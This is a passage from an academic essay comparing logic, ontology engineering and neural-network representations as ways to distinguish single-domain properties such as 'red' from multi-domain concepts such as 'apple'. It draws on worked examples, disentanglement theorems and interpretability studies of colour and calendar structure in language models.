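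One might then add that every apple has a colour, a shape and a taste. But so does many a red thing, such as a tomato. What makes "red" a property is that only a thing's colour matters to whether it is red. To put this into logic, let p and q range over the points of a conceptual space, and let colour(p) be the position of p in the colour domain. Then

∀p ∀q (colour(p) = colour(q) → (Red(p) ↔ Red(q)))

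In words, if two points have the same colour, either both are red or neither is. If we replace Red with Apple, the sentence becomes false, since an apple can have the same colour as a brick. Using shape or taste instead of colour doesn't make it true, since a wax apple can have the same shape as a real one and apple juice can taste the same as an apple. To get a true sentence for "apple", we have to hold several domains fixed together, so first-order logic can state the difference between properties and concepts.

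The variables need to range over points in a conceptual space, not just over actual things. In a room where all the apples are red and nothing else is, whether a thing is an apple would depend on its colour alone, but only by accident. The space also has points for things that aren't in the room.

Assigning each predicate a set doesn't erase the difference either. Masolo and Porello, in *Understanding Predication in Conceptual Spaces*, define a conceptual space as a set of points, each with a value in every domain, and a sharp concept as any subset of it. Red and Apple are then subsets of the same space, but they differ in shape because Red restricts points only in colour, while Apple restricts them in several domains. More generally, the geometry of conceptual spaces can be formulated in set theory, which is a first-order theory, so a logician can define anything that Gärdenfors can define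 geometrically.

So first-order predicates can express the difference. This achieves fairly little, though, because the axioms only work once somebody has supplied the domains.

### Sorts, frames and rocks

Researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence that stores facts in a form programs can reason with, have long used languages with more structure than plain predicates. Nicola Guarino, who studies the categories that such languages rely on, argues that the extra structure doesn't help by itself. Guarino (2009), in *The Ontological Level*, shows this with the sentence "there is a red apple". The plain version is

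∃x (Apple(x) ∧ Red(x))

Many-sorted logic divides things into sorts and lets each variable range over one sort. We can write ∃x:Apple Red(x), meaning that some apple is red. But we can equally write ∃x:Red Apple(x), as if the world contained instances of redness, some of which happened to be apples. Frames, which describe things by listing their attributes, have the same problem, since they can describe an apple whose colour is red or a red whose shape is apple. Description logics, the family of languages behind the Web Ontology Language (OWL), also allow the odd version. In all of these formalisms, any one-place predicate can be used as the noun.

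Some description logics also have "concrete domains", such as the numbers with their ordering, so one can define a heavy rock as a rock that weighs more than 100 kilograms. This allows for quality dimensions, but a concrete domain is only a set of values with some relations between them, and its designers don't have to ask which dimensions are integral. *The Semantic Web Needs More Cognition* follows Gärdenfors more closely, with a Conceptual Space Markup Language for building ontologies out of geometry, and calls for combining such geometry with the web's existing languages.

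Guarino's main example comes from a 1983 paper by Ronald Brachman, Richard Fikes and Hector Levesque. Their diagram of rock categories included "igneous rock", "sedimentary rock", "metamorphic rock", "large rock", "grey rock" and "pet metamorphic rock". They warned that it was dangerous to ask such a system how many kinds of rock there are, because each new attribute creates more categories. Yet many people learn at school that there are exactly three kinds. "Large rock" and "sedimentary rock" have the same logical structure, a conjunction of two predicates, but only "sedimentary rock" names a kind.

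Brachman and Levesque already knew about this sort of difference. In an earlier paper, they had stressed the need to distinguish a kind of transistor from a role that a transistor plays in a circuit. Guarino concludes that designers gave up such distinctions to get simpler logic and faster computation.

Guarino and Chris Welty developed a remedy, OntoClean, in which engineers label each predicate according to a few general tests. A predicate passes the identity test if it comes with a way of telling its instances apart and following them over time. It passes the rigidity test if its instances must keep it as long as they exist. "Apple" passes both tests, while "red" fails both, at least as an adjective, since a red car is still the same car after it is painted blue. "Student" passes the identity test, because students are people and we can tell people apart, but it isn't rigid, because a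 person stops being a student after graduating. By these tests, "sedimentary rock" is a type and "large rock" is not, provided that a rock can shrink and still be the same rock.

The identity test is easiest to see in counting. Guizzardi (2015), in *Logical, Ontological and Cognitive Aspects of Objects Types and Cross-World Identity*, imagines someone asking us to count the red in a room. Unlike with apples, we wouldn't know how to start, because a red shirt could count as one, or as five if we also count its two sleeves and two pockets.

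Guarino wanted to build such distinctions into the languages themselves, so that engineers would not have to rely on labels. Guizzardi's logic does something like this. It calls predicates that pass the identity test "sortals", and lets only sortals fix what a variable ranges over. "There are red tasty apples" becomes

(∃Apple, x)(tasty(x) ∧ red(x))

If we swap "apple" and "red" here, the result is no longer a sentence of the language, so the proof about swapping predicates fails. This requires a richer logic, with possible worlds as well as things. In this logic, whether "red" applies depends only on the state a thing is in at one world. The meaning of "apple" also has to include a way of tracing each apple from one world to another.

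### Kinds, qualities and domains

These remedies draw a real distinction, but it differs from Gärdenfors's. Guizzardi points out that "physical object" and "insurable item" apply to things as different as people and houses. These terms involve several domains, yet they don't supply a way of counting or tracing their instances. Conversely, Guarino imagines a painter whose palette has labels such as "cherry red" and "apple red". For the painter, "red" is a noun that covers several countable shades, including "apple red". Used this way, "red" passes both of Guarino's tests, although it still involves only colour. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because they agree about ordinary uses of "red" and "apple".

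Identity is a weakness of conceptual spaces. Gärdenfors represents an object as a point, but Guizzardi argues that an object then can't change. If John is a point in the region for college students and then leaves college, he has to become a different point, and therefore a different individual.

Masolo and Porello raise a related problem about incomplete knowledge. Suppose one record gives a thing's colour and shape, and another gives a thing's taste and weight. We can't tell from these two partial points whether they belong to the same thing. A mostly crimson apple with a small olive dot is also hard to place at any one point in the colour domain. Masolo and Porello therefore keep objects separate from their positions and refer to the objects by name. First-order logic already has such names. The "a" in Red(a) and Apple(a) lets us attribute both predicates to the same thing.

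The philosopher Barry Smith attacks "fantology", his name for the belief that the structure of the formula Fa reveals the structure of the world. In this formula, F stands for what is general and a for what is individual, so the fantologist concludes that the world has just two kinds of entity. Smith thinks this belief has hidden Aristotle's distinction between what a thing is, as in "John is a human being", and how it is at some time, as in "John is hungry". Gärdenfors quotes a similar complaint from Hanoch Ben-Yami, who argues that Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, mistook the uniform grammar of predicates for a uniform meaning.

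Smith's quarrel is with this way of reading predicate logic and not with the logic itself. He proposes six categories instead of two:

| | Things | Qualities | Processes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | apple | redness | ripening |
| Particular | this apple | this apple's redness | this apple's ripening |

To express these categories in first-order logic, Smith replaces ordinary predicates with a short list of fixed relations. In examples adapted here to apples, "a is an apple" becomes Inst(a, apple), meaning that a is an instance of the kind apple, and "a is red" becomes Exemp(a, redness), meaning that a exemplifies the quality redness. An axiom adds that whenever a thing exemplifies a quality, a particular instance of that quality belongs to the thing. The formulas for "red" and "apple" now look different.

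This notation also makes it harder to introduce "grue" without justification. In ordinary logic, we can combine any predicates into new ones with "not", "and" and "or". In Smith's version, "apple" and "redness" are names, which we can't combine this way. Anyone who wanted a quality of grueness would have to add a name for it and defend the addition.

But Smith's distinction between things and qualities doesn't depend on the number of domains either. Health, for example, is presumably a quality, though it may involve temperature, strength and appetite. Smith accepts that logic gives no guidance about which relations to put on his list, and that finding them takes other kinds of work. One could likewise add a relation between a quality and its domain. Guarino already connects the two approaches in DOLCE, an ontology he helped to develop, by treating predicates like "red" and "big" as reflecting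 regions of a quality space.

### Where the predicates come from

The remaining complaint is that logic doesn't explain why we have the predicates we do. In *Three Levels of Inductive Inference*, Gärdenfors illustrates this with a textbook program by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson that learns to recognise a class of playing cards. The program receives some cards that belong to the class and some that don't, and discards every rule that doesn't fit them. But somebody first has to choose which predicates the rules may use. The list might include "numbered", "face", "black" and "red" but leave out "bent" and "played with the left hand". Gärdenfors thinks that much of the inductive work is already done once these predicates have been chosen.

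He is right, and his point also applies to the logical remedies. The axiom about "red" presupposes a colour domain, and OntoClean relies on engineers to decide which predicates are rigid. Guarino remarks that an engineer who believes in reincarnation might not count even "person" as rigid.

Logic was never meant to explain where its predicates come from, however, and geometry explains it only in part. Given a space and some prototypes, Gärdenfors can say why "red" covers the shades it does. But the origin of the space's dimensions still needs explaining, which he calls a fundamental problem. He thinks some, such as colour and pitch, are probably innate. Children learn others. In Jean Piaget's experiments, for example, young children did not distinguish the volume of a liquid from its height in the glass. Scientists introduce still others, such as mass.

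Asking about dimensions instead of predicates is still progress. A few dimensions can generate many predicates, and psychologists can test which dimensions people use. But the theory of conceptual spaces doesn't explain how a learner gets from raw sensory input to a set of dimensions. Gärdenfors turns to the subconceptual level, and to neural networks in particular, for that explanation.

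## Do distributed codes erase the difference?

A network can learn to tell apples from bricks without learning domains such as colour, shape and taste. If every unit is a dimension, nothing in the list of dimensions groups them into domains. A conceptual space has few dimensions and fairly simple distances. Gärdenfors notes that an activation vector also contains noise and redundant detail from the input, and that a trained network may rely on very complex distances. He warns that people confuse the two because they call both vectors.

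The problem is worst in the hidden layers, between the input and the output. Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, picture each layer as a space and the connections between layers as transformations from one space to the next. The training data and the network's design give the input and output spaces meaning, but the spaces in between are hard to interpret. This matters in medicine, for example, where a doctor needs an explanation as well as a correct classification of a patient's symptoms.

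### Redness and roundness in two units

A very small network is enough to show the problem. Suppose it stores only a thing's redness c and its roundness s, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and mixes them across two units:

h₁ = 0.8c + 0.6s

h₂ = −0.6c + 0.8s

This is a distributed code, since each unit takes part in storing both quantities. It loses no information, because we can work backwards from the units:

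c = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂

s = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

Let a thing count as red if c is above 0.5, and as an apple if c + s is above 1.2. (The apple rule is crude, and a red ball would pass it.) In terms of the units, the rules are:

- Red: 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ > 0.5
- Apple: 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂ > 1.2

Both rules work like linear probes. Each reads a single direction in the plane of the two units, (0.8, −0.6) for red and (1.4, 0.2) for apple. Neither direction shows how many domains the rule draws on. Counting units would suggest the wrong answer, because the red rule depends heavily on both units and the apple rule almost entirely on the first.

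The difference appears once we vary the things themselves:

| | Redness | Roundness | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Red total | Apple total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red apple | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Brick | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.78 | −0.46 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Lime | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The apple and the brick differ only in roundness. Going from the apple to the brick changes both units and lowers the apple total below its threshold, but the red total stays at 0.9. The apple and the lime differ only in redness, and both totals change between them. So the red total depends on redness but not on roundness, while the apple total depends on both.

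This comparison works only because we already knew that the units store redness and roundness. Someone else might describe the same units with the quantities a = c + s and d = c − s. Whether a thing is an apple would then depend on a alone, while its redness, (a + d)/2, would depend on both, so "apple" would look like the property and "red" like the concept. The activity of the units is the same under either description. Goodman's "grue" and "bleen" raise the same problem for "green".

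Distances between activation vectors don't settle the question by themselves. Gärdenfors quotes Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, who point out that a network's activation space is also a similarity space, because similar vectors lie close together. But if two things differ by 1 in redness and 1 in roundness, they differ by 1.4 in the first unit and 0.2 in the second. The straight-line distance between them is √2 under either description, while the city-block distance is 2 when calculated from redness and roundness but only 1.6 when calculated from the units. Psychologists can compare such distances with people's similarity judgements, but an activation vector doesn't come with a rule for measuring distance.

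### A test that doesn't depend on the units

The comparison between the apple and the brick generalises to networks of any size. Suppose that every activation vector h in a layer is a sum of parts, one for each domain:

h = h_colour + h_shape + h_taste + …

Each part lies in its own subspace, and the subspaces are independent, so there is only one way to split h up. A yes-or-no rule f expresses a property of colour if its verdict depends on h only through h_colour. In other words,

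f(h + v) = f(h)

for every v that we can build from the subspaces of the other domains. If no single domain's part is enough to determine the verdict, f expresses a concept.

In the two-unit network, the colour subspace consists of the multiples of (0.8, −0.6), and the shape subspace of the multiples of (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0.6, 0.8) to an activation vector changes the apple total by 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 but leaves the red total unchanged, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The unchanged red total is the geometric counterpart of the logical axiom for "red", which requires the same verdict for any two points with the same colour.

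Rotating the space makes no difference to the test. Let R be a rotation that turns every activation vector h into Rh, and let f* be the rule that gives Rh the verdict that f gave h. Then

f*(Rh + Rv) = f(h + v) = f(h) = f*(Rh)

so f* ignores the rotated subspaces of the other domains, just as f ignored the original ones. The same argument works for any linear transformation that one can reverse, including one that stretches the space. The visual system seems to change coordinates in roughly this way. According to a passage by Charles Gallistel that Gärdenfors cites, the eye's three kinds of cone reduce the spectrum of light to three signals that can't go below zero, and by the time colour signals reach the primary visual cortex they can go either way from zero. No unit means what it meant before, but a property of colour is still a property of colour.

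When the subspaces for colour and shape are not orthogonal, the direction along which a network's activity changes with colour can differ from the direction that reads colour without interference from shape. Suppose the units were h₁ = c + s and h₂ = s. Raising redness would move the activation vector along (1, 0), but reading redness would require h₁ − h₂, whose direction is (1, −1).

The test depends on which dimensions belong to the same domain, not on how many dimensions there are. The property "red" needs a region in all three dimensions of colour, while a concept that involved only weight and temperature would need just two dimensions. We also can't count every subspace as a domain, because then every linear rule would pass the test. The apple rule depends only on the direction (1.4, 0.2), so we could call that direction a domain and "apple" a property. We therefore have to specify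 the domains before applying the test, because we can't get them from the activation vectors.

Many word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as vectors, have this freedom. Lieto and colleagues call their dimensions "essentially meaningless", in contrast with the quality dimensions of a conceptual space. Some of these models give each word two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is part of the context. They predict which words occur together by multiplying the corresponding entries of two vectors and adding the products. Rotating all the vectors together leaves these sums unchanged. The rotated vectors therefore predict the text exactly as well as the originals, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

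### Domains are not parts

In their 1988 critique of neural networks, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn also complained about missing structure, but of a different kind. In a symbolic system, the expression "A & B" contains the expression "A" as a part, so a rule can take any expression of the form "P & Q" and write down P, however complicated P is. In the simple network they use for comparison, one node stands for "A & B" and another for "A". Activity in the first node causes activity in the second, but neither node is part of the other. The labels on the nodes can make the network look more structured than it is, but changing them would not affect how it runs, much as an argument stays valid when we swap its predicate letters.

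Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it constituent structure. A pattern over a thousand units can still be a single unstructured symbol if none of its parts represents anything. Even parts that do represent something may not be enough. Suppose the pattern for "cup" includes a unit that stands for having a handle. They say this shows only that the network represents cups as having handles. "Has a handle" isn't a constituent of "cup" in the way that the word "Mary" is a constituent of the sentence "John loves Mary".

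A system could meet their demand without marking the difference between properties and concepts. "Red" and "apple" might both be simple symbols that combine freely with others, as they do in first-order logic. Conversely, a network could have perfectly separate domains and still fail to represent which qualities go together. Suppose the two-unit network represents a scene by adding the vectors of the things in it. One scene contains a red angular thing (redness 0.9, roundness 0.2) and a green round one (0.1 and 0.8). Another contains a red round thing (0.9 and 0.8) and a green angular one (0.1 and 0.2). Redness and roundness each add up to 1.0 in both scenes, so the units have the same values, 1.4 and 0.2. Knowing the colour and shape subspaces doesn't help, because the sum doesn't preserve which colour went with which shape.

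Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example of a network that represents a belief as a set of active features, such as "John is an agent", "loves" and "Mary is a patient". The set is the same whether John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, or John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Adding a feature for every combination would fix this, but the network would need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that a network can have the right structure only by implementing a symbolic system.

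Gärdenfors, in *How Logic Emerges from the Dynamics of Information*, replies that they are looking for representations in the wrong place. In most connectionist models it is patterns of activity that represent things, and these patterns can be combined. With four units, for example, the pattern (1, 1, 1, 0) contains both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) and can serve as their conjunction. The two share (0, 1, 0, 0), which can serve as their disjunction. A pattern implies every pattern it contains. Gärdenfors admits this structure is "not very spectacular", but he only wants to show that networks can have some structure.

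His construction answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge, but it doesn't distinguish patterns that involve one domain from patterns that involve several. If "red" is the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) and "red apple" is (1, 1, 1, 0), the second pattern contains the first, so "red apple" implies "red", as it should. But "scarlet" also implies "red" and could have the same pattern, (1, 1, 1, 0), although it involves only colour. A pattern that contains another is more specific, but the added detail may or may not come from another domain.

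### Smolensky's vectors

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave a more ambitious answer. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, he interpreted a network's variables as standing for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. In his reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, he asked what represents coffee in such a network. One might take the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtract the pattern for a cup without coffee. Shared features such as the porcelain surface and the handle cancel out, leaving features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". These represent coffee only as it occurs in a cup. The same subtraction would leave granules for a can of coffee and beans for a coffee tree. Smolensky concluded that these patterns do have constituents, but that a constituent changes with its context and resembles a fixed symbol only approximately.

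One could look for a colour subspace in the same way, by subtracting the vector for a green apple from the vector for an otherwise identical red one. This always works in the two-unit code, because the difference is a multiple of (0.8, −0.6) whatever the apple's shape. But colour might behave like Smolensky's coffee. The difference between red and brown hair might point in another direction, and the difference between red and white wine in a third. The network would then encode colour without a single flat subspace for it. The invariance test could still apply in a more general form, in which a rule expresses a property of colour if its output depends only on the colour that h encodes, however h encodes it. Such a code would be harder to find, since no single subtraction would reveal it.

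Smolensky also invented a scheme with fixed roles, the tensor product representation. Each role in a structure has a vector, and so does each filler, the thing that occupies the role. To bind a filler to a role, the scheme multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. It then adds up the results for all the roles:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

If we treat domains as roles and positions in them as fillers, the two-unit network is a very small case of this scheme:

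h = c (0.8, −0.6) + s (0.6, 0.8)

Here the role vector for colour is (0.8, −0.6), the role vector for shape is (0.6, 0.8), and each filler is a single number. To find the colour filler, we multiply h by (0.8, −0.6) entry by entry and add, which gives c. A larger network could also have a role for each object in a scene, so that the scene with the red angular thing and the green round thing no longer gets the same code as the other scene. Distributed codes can therefore represent both domains and which qualities belong to which object, if somebody sets them up to do so.

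But the activation vector doesn't show which roles produced it. We can also write the same vector as

h = h₁ (1, 0) + h₂ (0, 1)

with one role for each unit. Both expressions are correct. Colour and shape are roles in this network because the designer chose them and because the rest of the network, if it is to work as intended, reads the vector accordingly.

Philosophers disagree about whether such vectors have real constituents. Aydede writes in *Language of Thought* that the models are meant to be non-classical while still providing a combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, objects that Smolensky's vectors merely encode the tree structures of a symbolic system, and that trees which cause nothing can't explain how anyone thinks. It is fair to require that domains have causal effects too. If an outsider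 could find a colour subspace but no later layer used it, the subspace would tell us little about how the network represents colour.

### Maps that organise themselves

Gärdenfors himself names Kohonen's self-organising map as a kind of network that comes close to having a conceptual space. Its units usually form a flat grid, and each has a list of numbers as long as the input. For each input, the network finds the unit with the most similar list, then shifts the lists of that unit and its neighbours slightly towards the input. After many inputs, neighbouring units respond to similar things, so a map trained on colours might place red beside orange and orange beside yellow, even though no one labelled which colours are alike.

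A map like this reduces a complicated input to a few dimensions, but it doesn't necessarily divide those dimensions into domains. If the inputs vary only in redness and size, and evenly across the whole range of each, the rows of the grid may well line up with one and the columns with the other. "Red" would then be a band across the grid, and "small and red" a patch. If the inputs also vary in taste, texture and shape, the map has to represent all of these in two dimensions, and "red" may break up into patches scattered among the fruits. The designer also sets the number of dimensions, and the map can't add a third if two are too few.

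Radial basis function (RBF) networks allow a more explicit division. An RBF unit responds most strongly to one point in its input space, and less strongly as the input moves away from it. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (Chella, Frixione and Lieto, 2017) describes an interpretation by Christian Balkenius and Gärdenfors in which each set of these units corresponds to a set of integral dimensions. With one set of units for colour and another for shape, a rule for "red" could use only the colour set, while a rule for "apple" would need both. This satisfies the invariance test, but only because somebody decided which inputs go to which set. Chella, Frixione and Lieto accept this when they recommend conceptual spaces as "a sort of designing style" for making networks more transparent.

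They also suggest treating each RBF unit as a prototype, so that its activity measures how similar the input is to that prototype. A chimera, a lion with a goat's head, would then excite the lion and goat units equally, but so could an animal midway between a lion and a goat in every respect. Two measures of overall similarity can't show in which respects the animal resembles each prototype, which is what domains are supposed to record.

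The brain seems to separate some properties through its wiring. Gärdenfors points to separate cortical maps for vision, touch and hearing, each of which preserves the arrangement of the receptors that feed it. This helps explain how the brain separates colour from pitch, which arrive through different organs, but not how it separates colour from shape, since both arrive through the eyes.

Gärdenfors accepts that networks can have domains. He writes that conceptual dimensions "emerge" from self-organising neural systems and artificial networks, and his complaint about designers who build in structure is only about who deserves the credit. It is harder to say whether a network could find its domains without such help.

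### What unlabelled data cannot settle

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited observations would be enough to determine it. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that the separate factors behind a set of unlabeled inputs are not identifiable without further assumptions, even if the factors are statistically independent.

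The two-unit code shows why in the simplest case. Suppose that redness and roundness are independent and that each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then h₁ and h₂ follow the same bell curve. They are uncorrelated, because 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and because they are a rotation of two independent bell-curve variables, they are also independent. Plotting redness against roundness gives a round cloud of points, and so does plotting h₁ against h₂. Someone who saw only the inputs could therefore explain them equally well with either pair.

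The proof extends this to factors with other continuous distributions:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile.
2. Replace each percentile with the matching point on a bell curve.
3. Rotate the resulting points, as in the two-unit code.
4. Turn the rotated points back into percentiles, and the percentiles back into values on the original scales.

For example, a thing at the 84th percentile for redness and the 50th for roundness is at about 1 and 0 on the bell curve. The rotation turns these values into 0.8 and −0.6, which correspond to about the 79th and 27th percentiles. The new factors are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each depends on both redness and roundness. Infinitely many rotations produce infinitely many such pairs, and they all fit the unlabelled inputs equally well. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and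 found that random starting values and settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

The theorem rules out separating single factors, but domains require less separation than that. Hue and brightness both belong to the colour domain, so a code that mixed them would not harm it. However, the same rotations also mix colour with shape, which would harm the colour domain.

Separating the factors therefore requires an assumption about the network or the data. One, which Pierre Comon analysed in 1994, is that the network mixes independent factors linearly and that at most one of them follows a bell curve. If redness and roundness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their scatter plot fills a square. The plot of h₁ against h₂ is the same square tilted by about 37 degrees, and its edges reveal the original axes. The edges don't reveal the axes in the theorem's construction, because it bends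 the scales as well as rotating them.

Constraints on the units can help too. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington et al., 2023) proves that units tend to specialise in single factors if their activity can't be negative and the network keeps its activity and connection weights low. In the two-unit code, h₂ can go as low as −0.6, so the network would have to add 0.6 to keep it from being negative. With evenly spread inputs, the average total activity would then be 1.4, compared with 1.0 if one unit coded redness and the other roundness.

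These results are of limited help with domains because they concern factors that vary independently. The colour and sweetness of fruit are correlated, and Gärdenfors wants the concept "apple" to include that correlation. A method that looked for independent groups of dimensions might put colour and sweetness in the same group because they are correlated, but they aren't integral, since people can attend to either without the other.

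Other results use data from changing conditions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem and colleagues, 2020) showed that the factors are identifiable, up to simple changes of scale and order, if they are independent given some further observed variable, such as the season, and their distributions change enough with that variable. Suppose that in summer redness and roundness both have a variance of 1, as before, but that in winter the variance of redness rises to 4. They are still uncorrelated in winter, but the covariance of h₁ and h₂ is now 4 × 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = −1.44, so only the original pair is uncorrelated in both seasons.

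Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) come closest to what domains require in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They consider pairs of inputs that share some factors, called the content, and may differ in others, called the style. The network learns to give both inputs in a pair the same code while keeping its codes as varied as possible overall. They prove that under certain conditions, including that every aspect of style changes in some of the pairs, the code contains all of the content and none of the style. The theorem recovers the content as a block and leaves its dimensions mixed, which suits integral dimensions such as hue and brightness. It also allows the content to be correlated with the style.

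Pairs of things that have exactly the same colour but differ in every other way could teach a network the colour domain. Experience may supply some suitable pairs without a teacher, since a ball keeps its colour as it rolls from place to place. But what the network learns depends on the pairs. If they shared only their hue and differed in brightness and saturation, the same method would isolate hue and split the colour domain. If shape and colour always changed together, nothing in the pairs would lead the network to separate them. The resulting blocks match human domains only if the pairs hold fixed what people treat as one domain and vary the others.

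The strong reading of Gärdenfors's claim is therefore false for distributed codes, because they can contain domains, and when they do, the invariance test separates properties from concepts. The weak reading holds, and the theorem of Locatello and colleagues makes it more precise. Neither the format nor an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs guarantees that a network will divide its code into domains. But real networks have particular architectures and learn from particular data, often with labels or other signals about what matters. Researchers have to measure whether that is enough for these networks to keep domains apart.

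## Do trained networks keep domains apart?

To have a colour domain, a network needs a small part of its activation space that varies with colour and is independent of the parts for shape, taste and everything else. Researchers have found low-dimensional structures for many single qualities, including colours, weekdays and the length of a line of text. Fewer have checked whether two such structures are independent. The clearest evidence of independence comes from networks that process pictures of simple coloured shapes.

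### Domains by design

One way to get a domain is to train a network to produce it. *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2017) proposed using InfoGAN to do this for shape, whose dimensions nobody knows. InfoGAN is a pair of networks that learns from unlabelled pictures. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures, and the other tries to tell these pictures from real ones. The generator also receives a few extra numbers, which the other network has to recover from the picture, so each extra number needs a visible effect. When InfoGAN's inventors trained it on handwritten digits, the extra numbers came to control which digit appeared, how far it was rotated and how thick the strokes were. Bechberger and Kühnberger expected that on pictures of shapes, these numbers would become dimensions of shape.

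They suggested keeping colour out of the shape domain by training only on black shapes against a white background, or by penalising the network whenever its new dimensions correlated with the known colour dimensions. Both methods require someone to know in advance what to keep out. Colour and shape are correlated in pictures of fruit, so the penalty might also force the network to distort its shape dimensions. The 2017 paper contains no experiment.

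InfoGAN is one of many models designed to give each factor behind the data its own dimension. These models have had limited success, as experiments by Locatello and colleagues showed. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether such models cope better with new combinations of familiar factors. Other researchers look for domains in networks trained for different purposes, such as predicting text.

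### Colour from text alone

Language models that learn only from text are a hard test because they have never seen a colour. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested three early ones, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Their colour data came from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional map designed so that distances match the differences people see. Its axes run from dark to light, from green to red and from blue to yellow. The researchers put each colour word into hundreds of sentences of the form "the skirt is red" and averaged the models' activation vectors.

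Abdou and colleagues first tested whether colour words close together in CIELAB are also close together in the network. For the 18 most common colour words, the best layer of BERT reached a rank correlation of about 0.25, where 1 would mean that both spaces rank all pairs in the same order. They then fitted a linear map from the activation vectors to positions in CIELAB. This did much better, explaining about three quarters of the variation in the chips' positions beyond what such a map could explain when they shuffled the positions.

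The second result, the linear map, is more relevant to domains because a colour domain needs only a subspace. The map uses only three directions, one for each axis of CIELAB, whereas distances between whole activation vectors reflect everything the network encodes about a word, including its grammar. But simple counts of which words appear near each colour word supported a linear map almost as well as the networks did, so much of the structure is already present in the way people write about colours.

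Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, are more sceptical. They gave six newer models thousands of colour descriptions in several languages and compared the distances between activation vectors with distances in CIELAB. On a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match), most scores stayed below about 0.2. Scores peaked in the first few layers and fell by about 80 per cent by the last. Peak scores were three to four times higher for descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", than for those without one, such as "dull teal". Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how people describe colours in language rather than how colours look.

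Their low scores don't rule out a colour subspace, because these scores also came from comparing whole activation vectors. In the same study, a linear probe on the sixth layer of the model Mistral 7B distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. The early peak may just reflect shared words. In several models it came before the first layer had done any processing, and Loyola and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words in each description, so "dark green" and "light green" would be close together because both contain "green".

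The pattern is clearer in the few directions along which the vectors vary most. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, took colour names from an online survey and put each into a short prompt for an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors of 3,072 numbers. In the three directions of greatest variation, the colours formed a rough loop that followed the hue circle from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The loop is evidence for a dimension of hue, but it doesn't show how the model combines hue with brightness and saturation, because Modell and colleagues left out greyish and very bright colours.

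### Circles for weekdays and months

Weeks and years go round in circles too. Many interpretability researchers had assumed that a language model encodes each variable along a single direction, as a quantity that is larger or smaller. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for variables that need more than one. They call an encoded variable a feature, and a feature with several coordinates reducible if one can rotate its axes and divide the new coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

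- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- **Mixture:** for some inputs b is fixed at zero and only a varies, while the remaining inputs occupy a different part of the space. Their example is a code for breeds of dog in which each breed has its own axis, since only one breed is present at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation achieves either.

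Points on a circle are separable if we can rotate the circle so that their two coordinates are independent. Every value of the first coordinate then occurs with every value of the second, so the points form a grid. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so the grid can have at most two points in each row and two in each column, which makes four in all. Seven weekdays or twelve months spaced evenly around a circle are therefore inseparable. Four evenly spaced seasons are separable if they are equally common, because we can rotate the circle until they sit at the corners of an upright square.

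Real activation vectors are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the two conditions with scores. Their separability index measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation where it gives the least. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

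Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions, since an autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many neighbouring latents. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, they made 1,000 groups and found circles for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two indices, but they don't know whether the other high-ranking groups represent anything that people would recognise. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups and found only two obvious circles, again for the weekdays and the months. On these circles, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Gärdenfors would expect roughly these positions if "winter" is a region of the year.

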